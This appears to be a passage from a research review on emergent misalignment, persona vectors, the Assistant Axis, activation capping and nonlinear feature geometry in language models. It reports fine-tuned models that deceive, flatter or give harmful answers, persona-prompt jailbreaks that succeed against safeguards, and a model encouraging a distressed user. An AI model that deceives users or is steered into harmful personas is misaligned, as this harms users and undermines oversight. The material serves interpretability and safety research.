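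They also tested whether the three shared heads have the same function in each model by copying the heads' outputs from one fine-tune into another. For a fixed pair of answers to each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the misaligned answer. In the financial model this preference was 0.013. It fell to −0.107 when the three heads' outputs came from the original model, but only to −0.037 when they came from the medical model. The medical model's outputs therefore restored 0.070 of the 0.120 drop, or more than half. Across all six combinations of models, the average recovery per question ranged from 59% to 119%.

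This result comes from nine test questions, one model family and three datasets in the same format, none of them code. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model wrote. Any difference in content or style between the aligned and misaligned answers would affect all three directions and make them look more alike. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their directions may reflect content or style, so the effects of replacing and copying heads are stronger evidence than the match between rankings.

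### How much a shared direction could still explain

The original claim of convergence was about the medical, financial and sports datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues found nearly as much agreement between the medical and financial datasets in a different model family. Their results therefore limit the claim to a certain kind of training data but do not overturn it.

Insecure code is also a poor test of convergence, because it produces very little misalignment in many open models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on insecure code, and the average rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions was 0.00. When the misaligned answers are few or garbled, a difference in means is mostly noise, which moves cosines towards zero. If an estimated direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the true one, a true cosine of 0.8 with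 another direction will be measured as about 0.4.

But noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The four models that Li, Dai and colleagues trained on insecure code had an average evilness of 27.7 on 2,000 ordinary prompts, so they probably gave a fair number of misaligned answers. Ablating the insecure-code direction also greatly increased misalignment in the medical model, which would be unlikely if the direction were only noise.

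A more serious objection is that a difference in means captures every systematic difference between misaligned and aligned answers, including differences in format. The direction for medical advice and the direction for the same advice written as code have a cosine of 0.46, which suggests that format matters a great deal. If both directions have the same share of their squared length along a common component, and their remaining parts are perpendicular to each other, then their cosine equals that share. Under these assumptions, about 46% of each direction's squared length would be common to both formats.

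A common component could even exist when the cosine is close to zero. If it made up 40% of each direction's squared length and the remaining parts had a cosine of −0.73, the total would be

0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.73) ≈ −0.04

which is the value for medical advice and insecure code. This might happen if one model's misaligned answers contained more code than its aligned answers, and the other model's contained less. Comparing directions from answers with matched formats would test the possibility. OpenAI's toxic persona feature offers some support for a common component, because insecure code and wrong advice both made it more active, and a sparse autoencoder can separate format from misalignment better than a difference in means can.

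The hypothesis would still hold if the mixed directions shared a hidden component, but an operator who had only the mixed directions could not use that component as a control. The operator would first have to isolate it and then show that removing it reduces misalignment in models trained on both formats.

### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

Misaligned models may misbehave in different ways, whether or not they share a direction. The standard measure cannot show this, because it is only the share of misaligned answers to a small set of questions. Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, dangerous content, anti-human sentiment, abusive content, discrimination, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN). It has 3,202 test items drawn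 from existing benchmarks, about 400 per behaviour. The deception items, for example, pressure the model to deny a fact it has just been told is true.

They trained each of eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tunes. For every fine-tune they removed test items on the same subject as its training data, so that a model trained on bad financial advice gets no questions about finance. They scored each behaviour as the increase in its rate, divided by the largest increase still possible:

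Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Qwen3 32B, for instance, gave deceptive answers 57.2% of the time before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised this by 14.1 points on average, about a third of the largest possible increase (42.8 points), so the model's average Δ for deception is 0.33.

The average increase across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good answers to the same prompts, and used ordinary secure code as a looser control for insecure code. The controls averaged −0.02, compared with 0.23 for the misaligned models, so the increases come mainly from the bad answers in the training data. Loss of ability seems to explain little of the increase, since changes in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination correlated only weakly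 with changes in general ability.

Fine-tunes with similar overall rates often behaved differently. In 1,317 pairs that scored the same on the eight standard questions, the two fine-tunes typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most. The equivalent figure from resampling the test items for a single fine-tune was 0.07. Deception was the behaviour that differed most in 63% of the pairs whose largest difference exceeded 0.20.

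### What the figure of 1.63 measures

Domingues and colleagues nevertheless report that the eight behaviours have an effective dimension of only 1.63, and that the first principal component explains 77.5% of their variance. With the variance written as shares that add up to one, the participation ratio is

1 / (0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + …) ≈ 1.63

Shuffling the behaviour labels, which destroys any relation between behaviours, gave a ratio of 7.38. The first component also increases all eight behaviours. This looks like evidence that misalignment is close to one-dimensional.

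Before calculating the 77.5%, Domingues and colleagues took the profile of eight Δ values for each of the 104 fine-tunes and subtracted the average profile of all eight models trained on the same dataset. If one dataset made every model more sycophantic and another made every model more deceptive, the subtraction would remove that difference. Only the differences between models given the same training remain. The 77.5% therefore means that a model which changes more than others in one behaviour tends to change more in the rest. It does not show whether different kinds of training data cause the same kind of misbehaviour, which matters more for how many controls an operator would need. The effective dimension of the 13 average profiles would address that question, but Domingues and colleagues do not report it.

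The first component may partly measure how strongly one training recipe acts on each model. Ministral alone accounts for nearly 60% of the variance in the eight models' average scores, and it also lost 6.7 points of general ability. Qwen3.8, by contrast, hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture may have limited the adapters' effect, since 48 of its 64 layers mix information between tokens through a pathway that the adapters don't modify.

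They also list the rank correlation between each behaviour's Δ and the average Δ over all behaviours, which is not a correlation between pairs of behaviours. Over the 104 centred profiles, it is lowest for CBRN at 0.59 and deception at 0.65, and it lies between 0.74 and 0.92 for the other six. Some correlation is inevitable because each behaviour is part of the average; eight unrelated behaviours that varied equally would each have a correlation of about 0.35 with their own average. The correlations for single datasets are based on only eight models and are much less certain. For insecure code, the correlation for deception is −0.19, so the models that became worse overall did not tend to become more deceptive.

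### One dominant factor and different profiles

A dominant factor and different profiles can exist in the same data. The average scores of two models with similar totals, and of Ministral for comparison, show how:

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.271 | 0.262 | 0.730 |
| Sycophancy | 0.005 | 0.173 | 0.438 |
| Deception | 0.583 | 0.334 | 0.641 |
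| Dangerous content | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.643 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.254 | 0.244 | 0.462 |
| Abusive content | 0.162 | 0.191 | 0.644 |
| Discrimination | 0.224 | 0.170 | 0.698 |
| CBRN | 0.024 | 0.053 | 0.176 |
| Overall average | 0.217 | 0.197 | 0.565 |

Gemma and Qwen have nearly the same average, but Gemma became much more deceptive and hardly more sycophantic, while Qwen changed noticeably in both. Ministral scores higher than either on all eight behaviours. The squared distance between Gemma's profile and Ministral's is about 13 times the distance between Gemma's and Qwen's. Large differences like that between Gemma and Ministral therefore determine the first component, and the difference between Gemma and Qwen appears mostly in later ones.

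Comparing fine-tunes with equal overall rates holds the dominant factor roughly constant, so most of the remaining differences come from the other components. The second component explains only 9.8% of the variance, but it consists mainly of deception, so it can still reflect a large change in that one behaviour. The comparison also includes differences between datasets, which the calculation of 1.63 leaves out. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tunes on insecure code and on wrong mathematics both score 0.00 on the standard questions. However, training on insecure code increased discrimination by 0.18, and training on wrong mathematics increased deception by 0.31.

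The separate components for deception and CBRN are less certain than the dominant one. Domingues and colleagues used two language models to grade the answers, and measured their agreement with a human annotator using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On deception κ was 0.44 for one grader and 0.36 for the other, and on CBRN it was 0.30 for both, the lowest values of the eight behaviours. These estimates are rough because they come from about 22 answers per behaviour. If the graders misjudge certain styles of answer, and models differ in style, part of what looks like an independent kind of misbehaviour could come from the grading.

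## How many dimensions separate a model's personas

If narrow fine-tuning brings out a malicious character that a model can already play, the number of ways a model can go wrong may depend on how many independent ways its characters differ. Researchers have estimated the number of independent differences by having models play hundreds of characters and counting the principal components of the resulting activations. They found far fewer components than characters, but the count depends on which characters they chose.

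### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a character trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced the method, which uses system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that tell the model either to show the trait or to suppress it. The model answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the vector is the difference between its average activations over the tokens of the two sets of answers. Because the prompts elicit the trait, this method doesn't require a model that already misbehaves, unlike deriving misalignment directions from misaligned fine-tuned models.

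Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe vectors for seven traits (evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour) that Chen and colleagues extracted from two small open models. An activation's component along a vector indicates how strongly the model is expressing the trait, and adding the vector strengthens that trait. The vectors also predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's character, and steering with them could control the change. But some of the traits shifted together during fine-tuning, so the seven vectors may not provide seven independent controls.

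### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles with another language model's help, including gamer, oracle and hive. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. With five system prompts per role, each model gave 1,200 answers in each role.

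A language model then judged whether each answer played the role fully or only partly. A partial answer showed some of the role's attributes but still identified the speaker as an AI. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations of full and partial answers separately, so one role could produce two vectors. After dropping sets with fewer than ten answers, they had 377 to 463 vectors per model.

Capturing 70% of the variance among these vectors took 4 principal components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. If the vectors were all perpendicular and equally long, it would take between 264 and 324, so the characters share a great deal of structure. The models still differ widely. Llama had the fewest vectors, so the number of vectors does not explain why it needed the most components.

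The first component is nearly the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues found that the roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. The other components differ more. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers and amateurs, while in Gemma it runs from informal roles such as chef and bartender to systematic ones such as theorist. Gemma's third component has almost nothing in common with the third component of either other model. Each model may therefore have only a few main axes, but an operator could not assume that another model has the same ones.

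### What the first component measures

The first component runs from evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end to bards, ghosts and bohemians at the other. The default Assistant, the character the model plays when nobody assigns it a role, lies almost at the evaluators' end, but well inside the range of the roles on each of the next nine components. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as a measure of similarity to the Assistant. They also subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average of the default Assistant, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 at each model's middle layer, so at least half of its squared length lies along that component.

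The choice of vectors may partly explain why this axis comes first. At least 102 of the 275 roles in each model must have produced both a full and a partial version, since there are that many more vectors than roles. The two versions of a role differ mainly in whether the model still calls itself an AI, which adds variation along the axis between the Assistant and other personas. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, where no such doubling occurs, and the first component again separated traits expected of the Assistant, such as conscientious and calm, from traits such as flippant and bitter.

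Steering along the axis changes who the model claims to be. When the unsteered Qwen model was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to come from São Paulo. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose, so the axis evidently affects some aspects of writing style as well as identity.

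Part of this structure seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma model's role-play answers through its base model, which has had no training as an assistant, and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. However, both models processed the same text, in which a pirate's answers differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and style. The match shows that the base model distinguishes written characters along nearly the same axes, but not that it would use these axes when writing.

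Lu and colleagues steered two base models by adding the Assistant Axis to their activations as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". This made the completions more likely to describe supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to describe a religious or spiritual purpose. The axis therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from pretraining, with the AI identity added later.

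The axis may mean something different while the model is processing a user's message. Beckmann and Butlin followed a conversation in which a user gradually persuades Qwen 3 32B that it is conscious. Holding the model near the Assistant end while it wrote its answers hardly changed its position on the axis during the user's messages. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those messages. In a second experiment, they moved the stored attention data from the model's earlier answers about 15% towards the Assistant. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten tries before the edit and a language model in all ten after it. Both experiments are preliminary, but the second suggests that a model partly reconstructs its current persona from its earlier answers.

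### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to keep models in character with a method they call activation capping. With v as the unit vector towards the Assistant and τ as a threshold, each activation becomes

h′ = h − v · min(vᵀh − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, an activation with a component of 3 along v gives a minimum of −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the component to 5. An activation with a component of 8 gives a minimum of 0 and is unchanged. Unlike steering or ablation, capping changes only activations that are too far from the Assistant.

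Lu and colleagues tested capping with 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona willing to help with a harmful request. Without capping, 65% to 89% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. Capping eight layers of Qwen or 16 layers of Llama reduced the number of harmful answers by nearly 60%, which still left more than a quarter of the attacks successful. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some settings slightly improved them. They chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same prompts and tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

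Models can drift from the Assistant persona without being attacked. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the model's reply acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contacting other people. Capping therefore helped with deliberate jailbreaks, reinforced delusions and the encouragement of suicidal thoughts, even though these problems look quite different.

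### How much of the activations is persona

Lu and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in ordinary use falls within persona space. On 18,777 responses to real user conversations, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

These percentages do not measure how much of a model's behaviour depends on its persona. In ordinary conversations a model mostly remains the Assistant, so differences between characters rarely appear. Some of the variance within persona space may also be unrelated to character. A conversation about software could move the activations towards the engineer, and one about poetry towards the bard, even if the Assistant answered both in the same way.

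The remaining variance could also contain behaviour that the role vectors barely capture. Each vector averages over the same 240 questions, which mostly removes behaviour that a role shows on only a few of them. Suppose a character lies whenever someone asks about its mistakes, and 5 of the 240 questions do so. The average then contains only about 2% of the shift in activations that accompanies these lies. Variance scales with the square of the shift, so the lies contribute about 0.04% of the variance they would if the character lied in every answer. Even a serious failure could therefore have almost no effect on the variance in persona space if it has a specific trigger.

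### Hundreds of traits, or only a few

A second large study, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), used traits instead of characters. The traits came from a website where volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as joyful to miserable. For each end of a scale, the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to respond to ten scenarios as a character with an extreme rating, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. They then subtracted the average activation for one end from the average for the other, which gave 385 trait directions.

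Two components explain 59% of the variance among these directions. The first (37%) concerns competence, with scales such as knowledgeable to ignorant, and the second (22%) concerns warmth, with scales such as friendly to unfriendly. No other component reaches 10%. The participation ratio is therefore very low for 385 directions, between 4.4 and 5.4 depending on how the remaining 41% of the variance is distributed.

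Psychologists have long found the same two dimensions in how people judge one another, and the resemblance extends beyond these two. Geng and colleagues compared the correlations between the model's trait directions with those between the volunteers' ratings, and the two sets matched at 0.77. The match was still 0.71 after they left out pairs of traits that people treat as near-synonyms. Part of it may come from prompts that named characters the volunteers had rated. On the 220 traits where a comparison was possible, the match was 0.78 with these prompts and 0.64 with prompts that named only the trait. The model's directions therefore seem to reflect how people think about personality. However, Geng and colleagues studied only one model and did not test whether its behaviour depends on this geometry.

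Studies of a few traits also report low counts, but these are much less informative. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, extracted one direction for each of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, extracted eight directions for styles of reasoning, such as planning and verifying. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the value for the same number of perpendicular vectors of equal length, which share no structure.

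| Study | Vectors per model | Result | With no shared structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | 5 traits | 3 components explain 93% to 96% | 3 components explain 75% |
| Herrmann and colleagues | 8 reasoning styles | Effective dimension of 1.9 to 3.7 | 8 |
| Lu and colleagues, traits | About 240 | 4 to 7 components explain 70% | About 168 components |
| Lu and colleagues, roles | 377 to 463 | 4 to 19 components explain 70% | 264 to 324 components |
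| Geng and colleagues | 385 traits | 2 components explain 59% | 2 components explain 0.5% |

The Big Five result is less impressive than it looks, because five centred vectors span at most four dimensions. Their participation ratio is about 2.5 to 2.8, which indicates some overlap, but even five unrelated traits would have given a maximum of 4. Bhandari and colleagues showed that the directions can raise and lower all five traits in several models. This is evidence that each trait has a direction, but it is little evidence of how many dimensions a larger set of traits would need.

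Herrmann and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct from the components of its activations along the directions for the eight reasoning styles. Random directions worked about as well. A small set of vectors can therefore summarise a model's activations usefully even if the vectors' labels play no part in the prediction.

### How the choice of characters affects the count

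A large sample of vectors avoids the ceiling that a small one puts on the number of dimensions, but the result still depends on which traits the researcher chose. Principal component analysis gives an axis more weight the more often the list of traits repeats it. Suppose that a model has three perpendicular traits, warmth, honesty and humour, and that a researcher extracts ten directions of equal length. If eight of the ten come from synonyms for warmth, then warmth accounts for 80% of the variance (measured around zero) and the participation ratio is about 1.5. If the researcher instead uses four words for warmth and three for each of the other traits, the ratio for the same model is about 2.9.

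Geng and colleagues' list contains many scales close to warmth, including cruel to kind, grumpy to cheery, and forgiving to vengeful. This may reflect what people care about in fictional characters, but it doesn't make warmth more important to a model's failures. Lu and colleagues obtained their list with the help of a language model, so it probably favours characters that such a model readily generates. Their results show how much the sample matters, since Llama needed 19 components for roles but only 7 for traits. Some of this difference could arise because the two analyses extracted their vectors differently.

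A rare character contributes little variance, however distinctive it is. Among 400 vectors of similar length, one that is perpendicular to all the others adds about 0.25% of the total. A 70% threshold leaves out 30% of the variance, as much as 120 such characters would contribute. If one of them was the only character on the list that would sabotage its user's work, the 4 or 19 components counted could leave out sabotage altogether.

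Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete and likely misses some dimensions of persona. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, because they knew of only one such study. A useful next step would be to compile a second, independent list of harmful and unusual characters and measure how much of the variance among them the existing components explain. If the components explained most of it, the claim that personas differ along only a few dimensions would be much more convincing.

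### Persona space after harmful fine-tuning

A control based on persona space would be of little use if harmful training rearranged the space. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found in *Intrinsic Guardrails* that the geometry of personality traits was highly stable between aligned models and fine-tunes with emergent misalignment. The traits included the Big Five, the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and behaviours specific to language models, such as sycophancy. Vectors from the original instruction-tuned model could still regulate misalignment in the fine-tunes.

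Surprisingly, ablating the evil persona vector, or a related vector for social valence (roughly, how good or bad a trait is towards others), raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying these vectors reduced it to below 3%. Both results make sense if the model's activations normally point away from evil, which may also be why ablating the insecure-code direction made a medical fine-tune worse. An operator who ablated the evil vector because of its name, without testing the effect, would have made the model worse.

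Costa and Vicente found that harmful training does affect how a model plays its characters. They had models answer a questionnaire on moral values in 100 personas. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Across four models, fine-tuning also made answers to the same question in the same persona less consistent, and insecure code had a larger effect than secure code. General knowledge hardly changed, so the models had not simply become less capable.

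The modest fall in participation ratio that Costa and Vicente measured across persona prompts could occur without any change in the axes along which personas vary. Suppose personas vary along three axes with variances of 5, 3 and 2, which gives a ratio of 2.6. If training raises the first variance to 7 without changing the axes, the ratio falls to 2.3, a drop of about 12%. Directions extracted before the training would still align with the axes, although the same coefficient might affect behaviour differently.

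### Small components that matter for behaviour

The largest component of persona space does not separate harmless characters from harmful ones. Lu and colleagues assigned the models each of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. Models whose first answer lay near the Assistant very rarely complied. Across all the roles, however, the correlation between distance from the Assistant and the rate of harmful answers was only 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

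Some other direction must distinguish the two, and it need not be prominent. Of Qwen's first three components, the third comes closest, with caregivers and healers at one end and hackers, spies and saboteurs at the other. None of the first three components in Gemma or Llama has such a clear contrast. Nadaf likewise chose the contrast between reckless and careful speakers for its relevance to misalignment, not for its share of the variance among all characters.

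Keeping a model close to the Assistant avoids the need to find every such direction, because it excludes the angel as well as the demon. This is acceptable for a customer-service system, but a drawback for a model that people use to write fiction. It also protects only against failures in which the model leaves the Assistant's character. A model that flatters its users or invents facts could stay within the permitted range if it remained a polite and methodical assistant.

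## Features that are circular, curved or more numerous than dimensions

Counting directions is a way to count controls only if models represent behaviours as directions. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022 by claiming that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here is anything about an input that researchers try to measure in the activations or change by editing them, such as grammatical gender or flattery.

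*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Several counterexamples contradict the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, because some features could still be directions even if others are not.

Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how it is described. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a feature off the activations, on a small transformer that had learned to play the board game Othello. The probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time. When the researchers instead labelled the pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. A behaviour that seems to have no direction may likewise have one under a better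 description.

### More features than dimensions

A language model presumably distinguishes many more concepts than its residual stream has perpendicular directions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes how this could be possible under the superposition hypothesis. Features occupy nearly perpendicular directions, and only a few are active at a time, so they interfere little with one another. Many more directions fit if they need not be exactly perpendicular. By a standard bound on random vectors, 4,096 dimensions can hold at least 28,000 directions whose pairwise cosines all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and more than 10¹⁷ if the limit is 0.2.

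Three feature directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane show why it matters that few features are active at once. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation has a component of 1 along its direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. A later layer that ignores negative components reads all three correctly. But if all three features are active with strength 1, their vectors add up to zero, so the layer detects none of them.

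The same example shows that a long list of features can fit in a small subspace, where raising one feature lowers others.

Sparse autoencoders provide much of the evidence for superposition in large models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 10 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o has 2.1 million. Many dictionary entries have a clear meaning and affect behaviour. For example, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge. However, researchers choose a dictionary's size before training it, so the size doesn't show how many features the model has. An autoencoder may also use many entries to cover a single multidimensional feature.

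### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that cannot be broken down into single directions. They needed a definition first, since any two unrelated features together take up two dimensions. In their definition, a feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

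- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The parts are never active together, as with features for different breeds of dog.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or parts that are never nonzero together. A circle is irreducible. The coordinates of a point on a unit circle satisfy a² + b² = 1 however the axes are rotated, so knowing a leaves at most two possible values for b, and the two are not independent. Both are also nonzero almost everywhere on the circle.

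Real activations fit such definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each candidate fits. They measured how much information the two coordinates have in common at the rotation that minimises it, and what fraction of the points fits into a thin band around a line.

Engels and colleagues searched for circular features using sparse autoencoders, which tend to split such a feature across many dictionary entries. Two entries would be enough to span a circle, but both would have to be active at nearly every point, and training penalises activity. The autoencoder is therefore likely to learn many similar entries around the circle. The researchers grouped entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted their principal components. In GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, and in the open model Mistral 7B, they found groups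 in which the days of the week or the months of the year lie in order around a circle. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekday group ranked 9th and the month group 28th on the researchers' combined score.

They then tested whether models use the circles to calculate. The prompts asked, for instance, which day is two days from Monday or which month is four months from January. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Finding a circle in a model therefore does not show that the model can calculate with it.

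Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation at the word for the starting day, which they first reduced to five principal components. They fitted a linear map from these components to a circle, moved the resulting point to the position of another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this shifted the models' output towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. The plane was therefore nearly sufficient to represent the starting day in those layers. Months gave similar results.

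Fitting the map required knowing which day each prompt named, so Engels and colleagues repeated the test at layer 8 of Mistral with the plane that their grouping method had found from the autoencoder. The model favoured the new answer by 2.01 logits (scores that the model converts into probabilities), compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the labelled days. When they reused both planes at layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder plane still gave a margin of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. The autoencoder plane may therefore be closer to what the model uses.

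In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday. This suggests that positions between the days also have a meaning, and that the days are not just seven separate points that happen to form a ring.

### Why a fixed vector leaves the circle

If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. With Monday at an angle of zero, Friday is four days later, at 4/7 of a full turn, or about 206 degrees. Monday is then at (1, 0) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The circle spans two directions, but a single number, the angle, determines a day's position on it.

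The vector from Monday to Friday is (−1.90, −0.43). An operator might hope that adding it would also move Tuesday four days forward, to Saturday. Tuesday sits at (0.62, 0.78), and the sum is (−1.28, 0.35). This point lies outside the circle, at 1.32 times its radius, and the nearest day is Thursday. Adding a fixed vector shifts the whole circle sideways, and the shifted circle meets the original in at most two points. A rotation by φ = 206 degrees, however, moves every day forward by four:

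(x, y) → (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

Steering at half strength fails differently. Adding half of the Monday-to-Friday vector to Monday gives (0.05, −0.22), which is near the centre of the circle and far from every day's position.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, observed this in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with successive points on the way from one answer to another, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two ends. On the curve, probability passed through the neighbouring answers in order. On the straight line, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and unrelated words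 sometimes became more likely than any answer near the path. The table gives their measure of how far the model's output strayed from its normal outputs, accumulated over the path:

| Question | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight line and the curve end at the same activation, so both reach the intended answer. An operator who only wants to switch a model from one known state to another can use the straight line. The curve matters when the operator wants an intermediate setting or when inputs start from different states.

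### Curves that bend through further dimensions

Modell and colleagues plotted the weekday and month features of Mistral in three dimensions and found that they form loops that also bend up and down in the third dimension. They found similar loops for colours and calendar dates in an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie in almost perfect order along a curve with two ends.

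Storing a feature along a curve may make it more useful to later layers, which read the residual stream through linear projections. Suppose a model stores a number z between 0 and 1 on a straight line. A projection can then only rise or fall steadily with z. If the model stores the pair (z, z²) instead, a projection can compute z − z², which peaks in the middle of the range. More complicated functions need more dimensions, although z is still a single number.

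Gurnee and colleagues traced a feature of this kind through a complete task in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where lines end in text with a fixed line width, the model has to count characters. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components capture 95% of the variance among the averages. The counts form a twisting curve within these six dimensions. Ten dictionary features cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts, so an inventory of dictionary features would list this one quantity ten times.

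If the model represented 150 counts along a single dimension, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need enormous activations. A curve avoids this and also lets the model compare two quantities by rotating one onto the other. In the residual stream, the vectors for the current count and for the line width have cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. Some attention heads rotate the two curves until a count nearly coincides with a slightly larger width, which signals that the end of the line is near.

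To test the curve's role, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Each edit added a vector, but the right vector depended on both the current count and the desired one.

### Steering by angle and by basin

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, turned rotation into a general steering method. They choose a plane with perpendicular unit vectors b₁ and b₂, write Ph for the projection of an activation h onto it, and set the angle within the plane to θ:

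h′ = h − Ph + |Ph|(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

Rotating an activation h within a plane leaves the part of h outside the plane unchanged and preserves the length of the part inside it. If the length of h is held fixed, addition and ablation are special cases of rotation in the plane that h forms with the steering direction. Adding the steering vector turns h towards that direction, and ablation turns h to 90 degrees from it. Many current models rescale activations to a standard length before each block, so an activation's direction matters more than its length.

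One can rotate activations in any plane, so successfully steering a behaviour this way does not show that the behaviour is circular. Vu and Nguyen take a behaviour's difference-in-means direction as the plane's first axis, b₁, and derive the second, b₂, from how that direction varies across layers. They acknowledge that this choice is a heuristic and may not suit every behaviour or model. Setting every activation to the same angle made two 3-billion-parameter models incoherent over a wide range of angles. Rotating only activations with a positive component along b₁ kept the text more coherent.

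Other evidence suggests that steering can have uneven effects even along one straight direction. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, passed circles of activations through several layers of open models and measured where the layers squeeze neighbouring points together and where they spread them apart. Activations from real text lie in regions where the layers squeeze points together, which they call basins, separated by barriers where the layers spread points apart. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones mostly share one basin. A small push within a basin therefore tends to fade in later layers, while a push across a barrier can change the output. Along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusing and another for complying.

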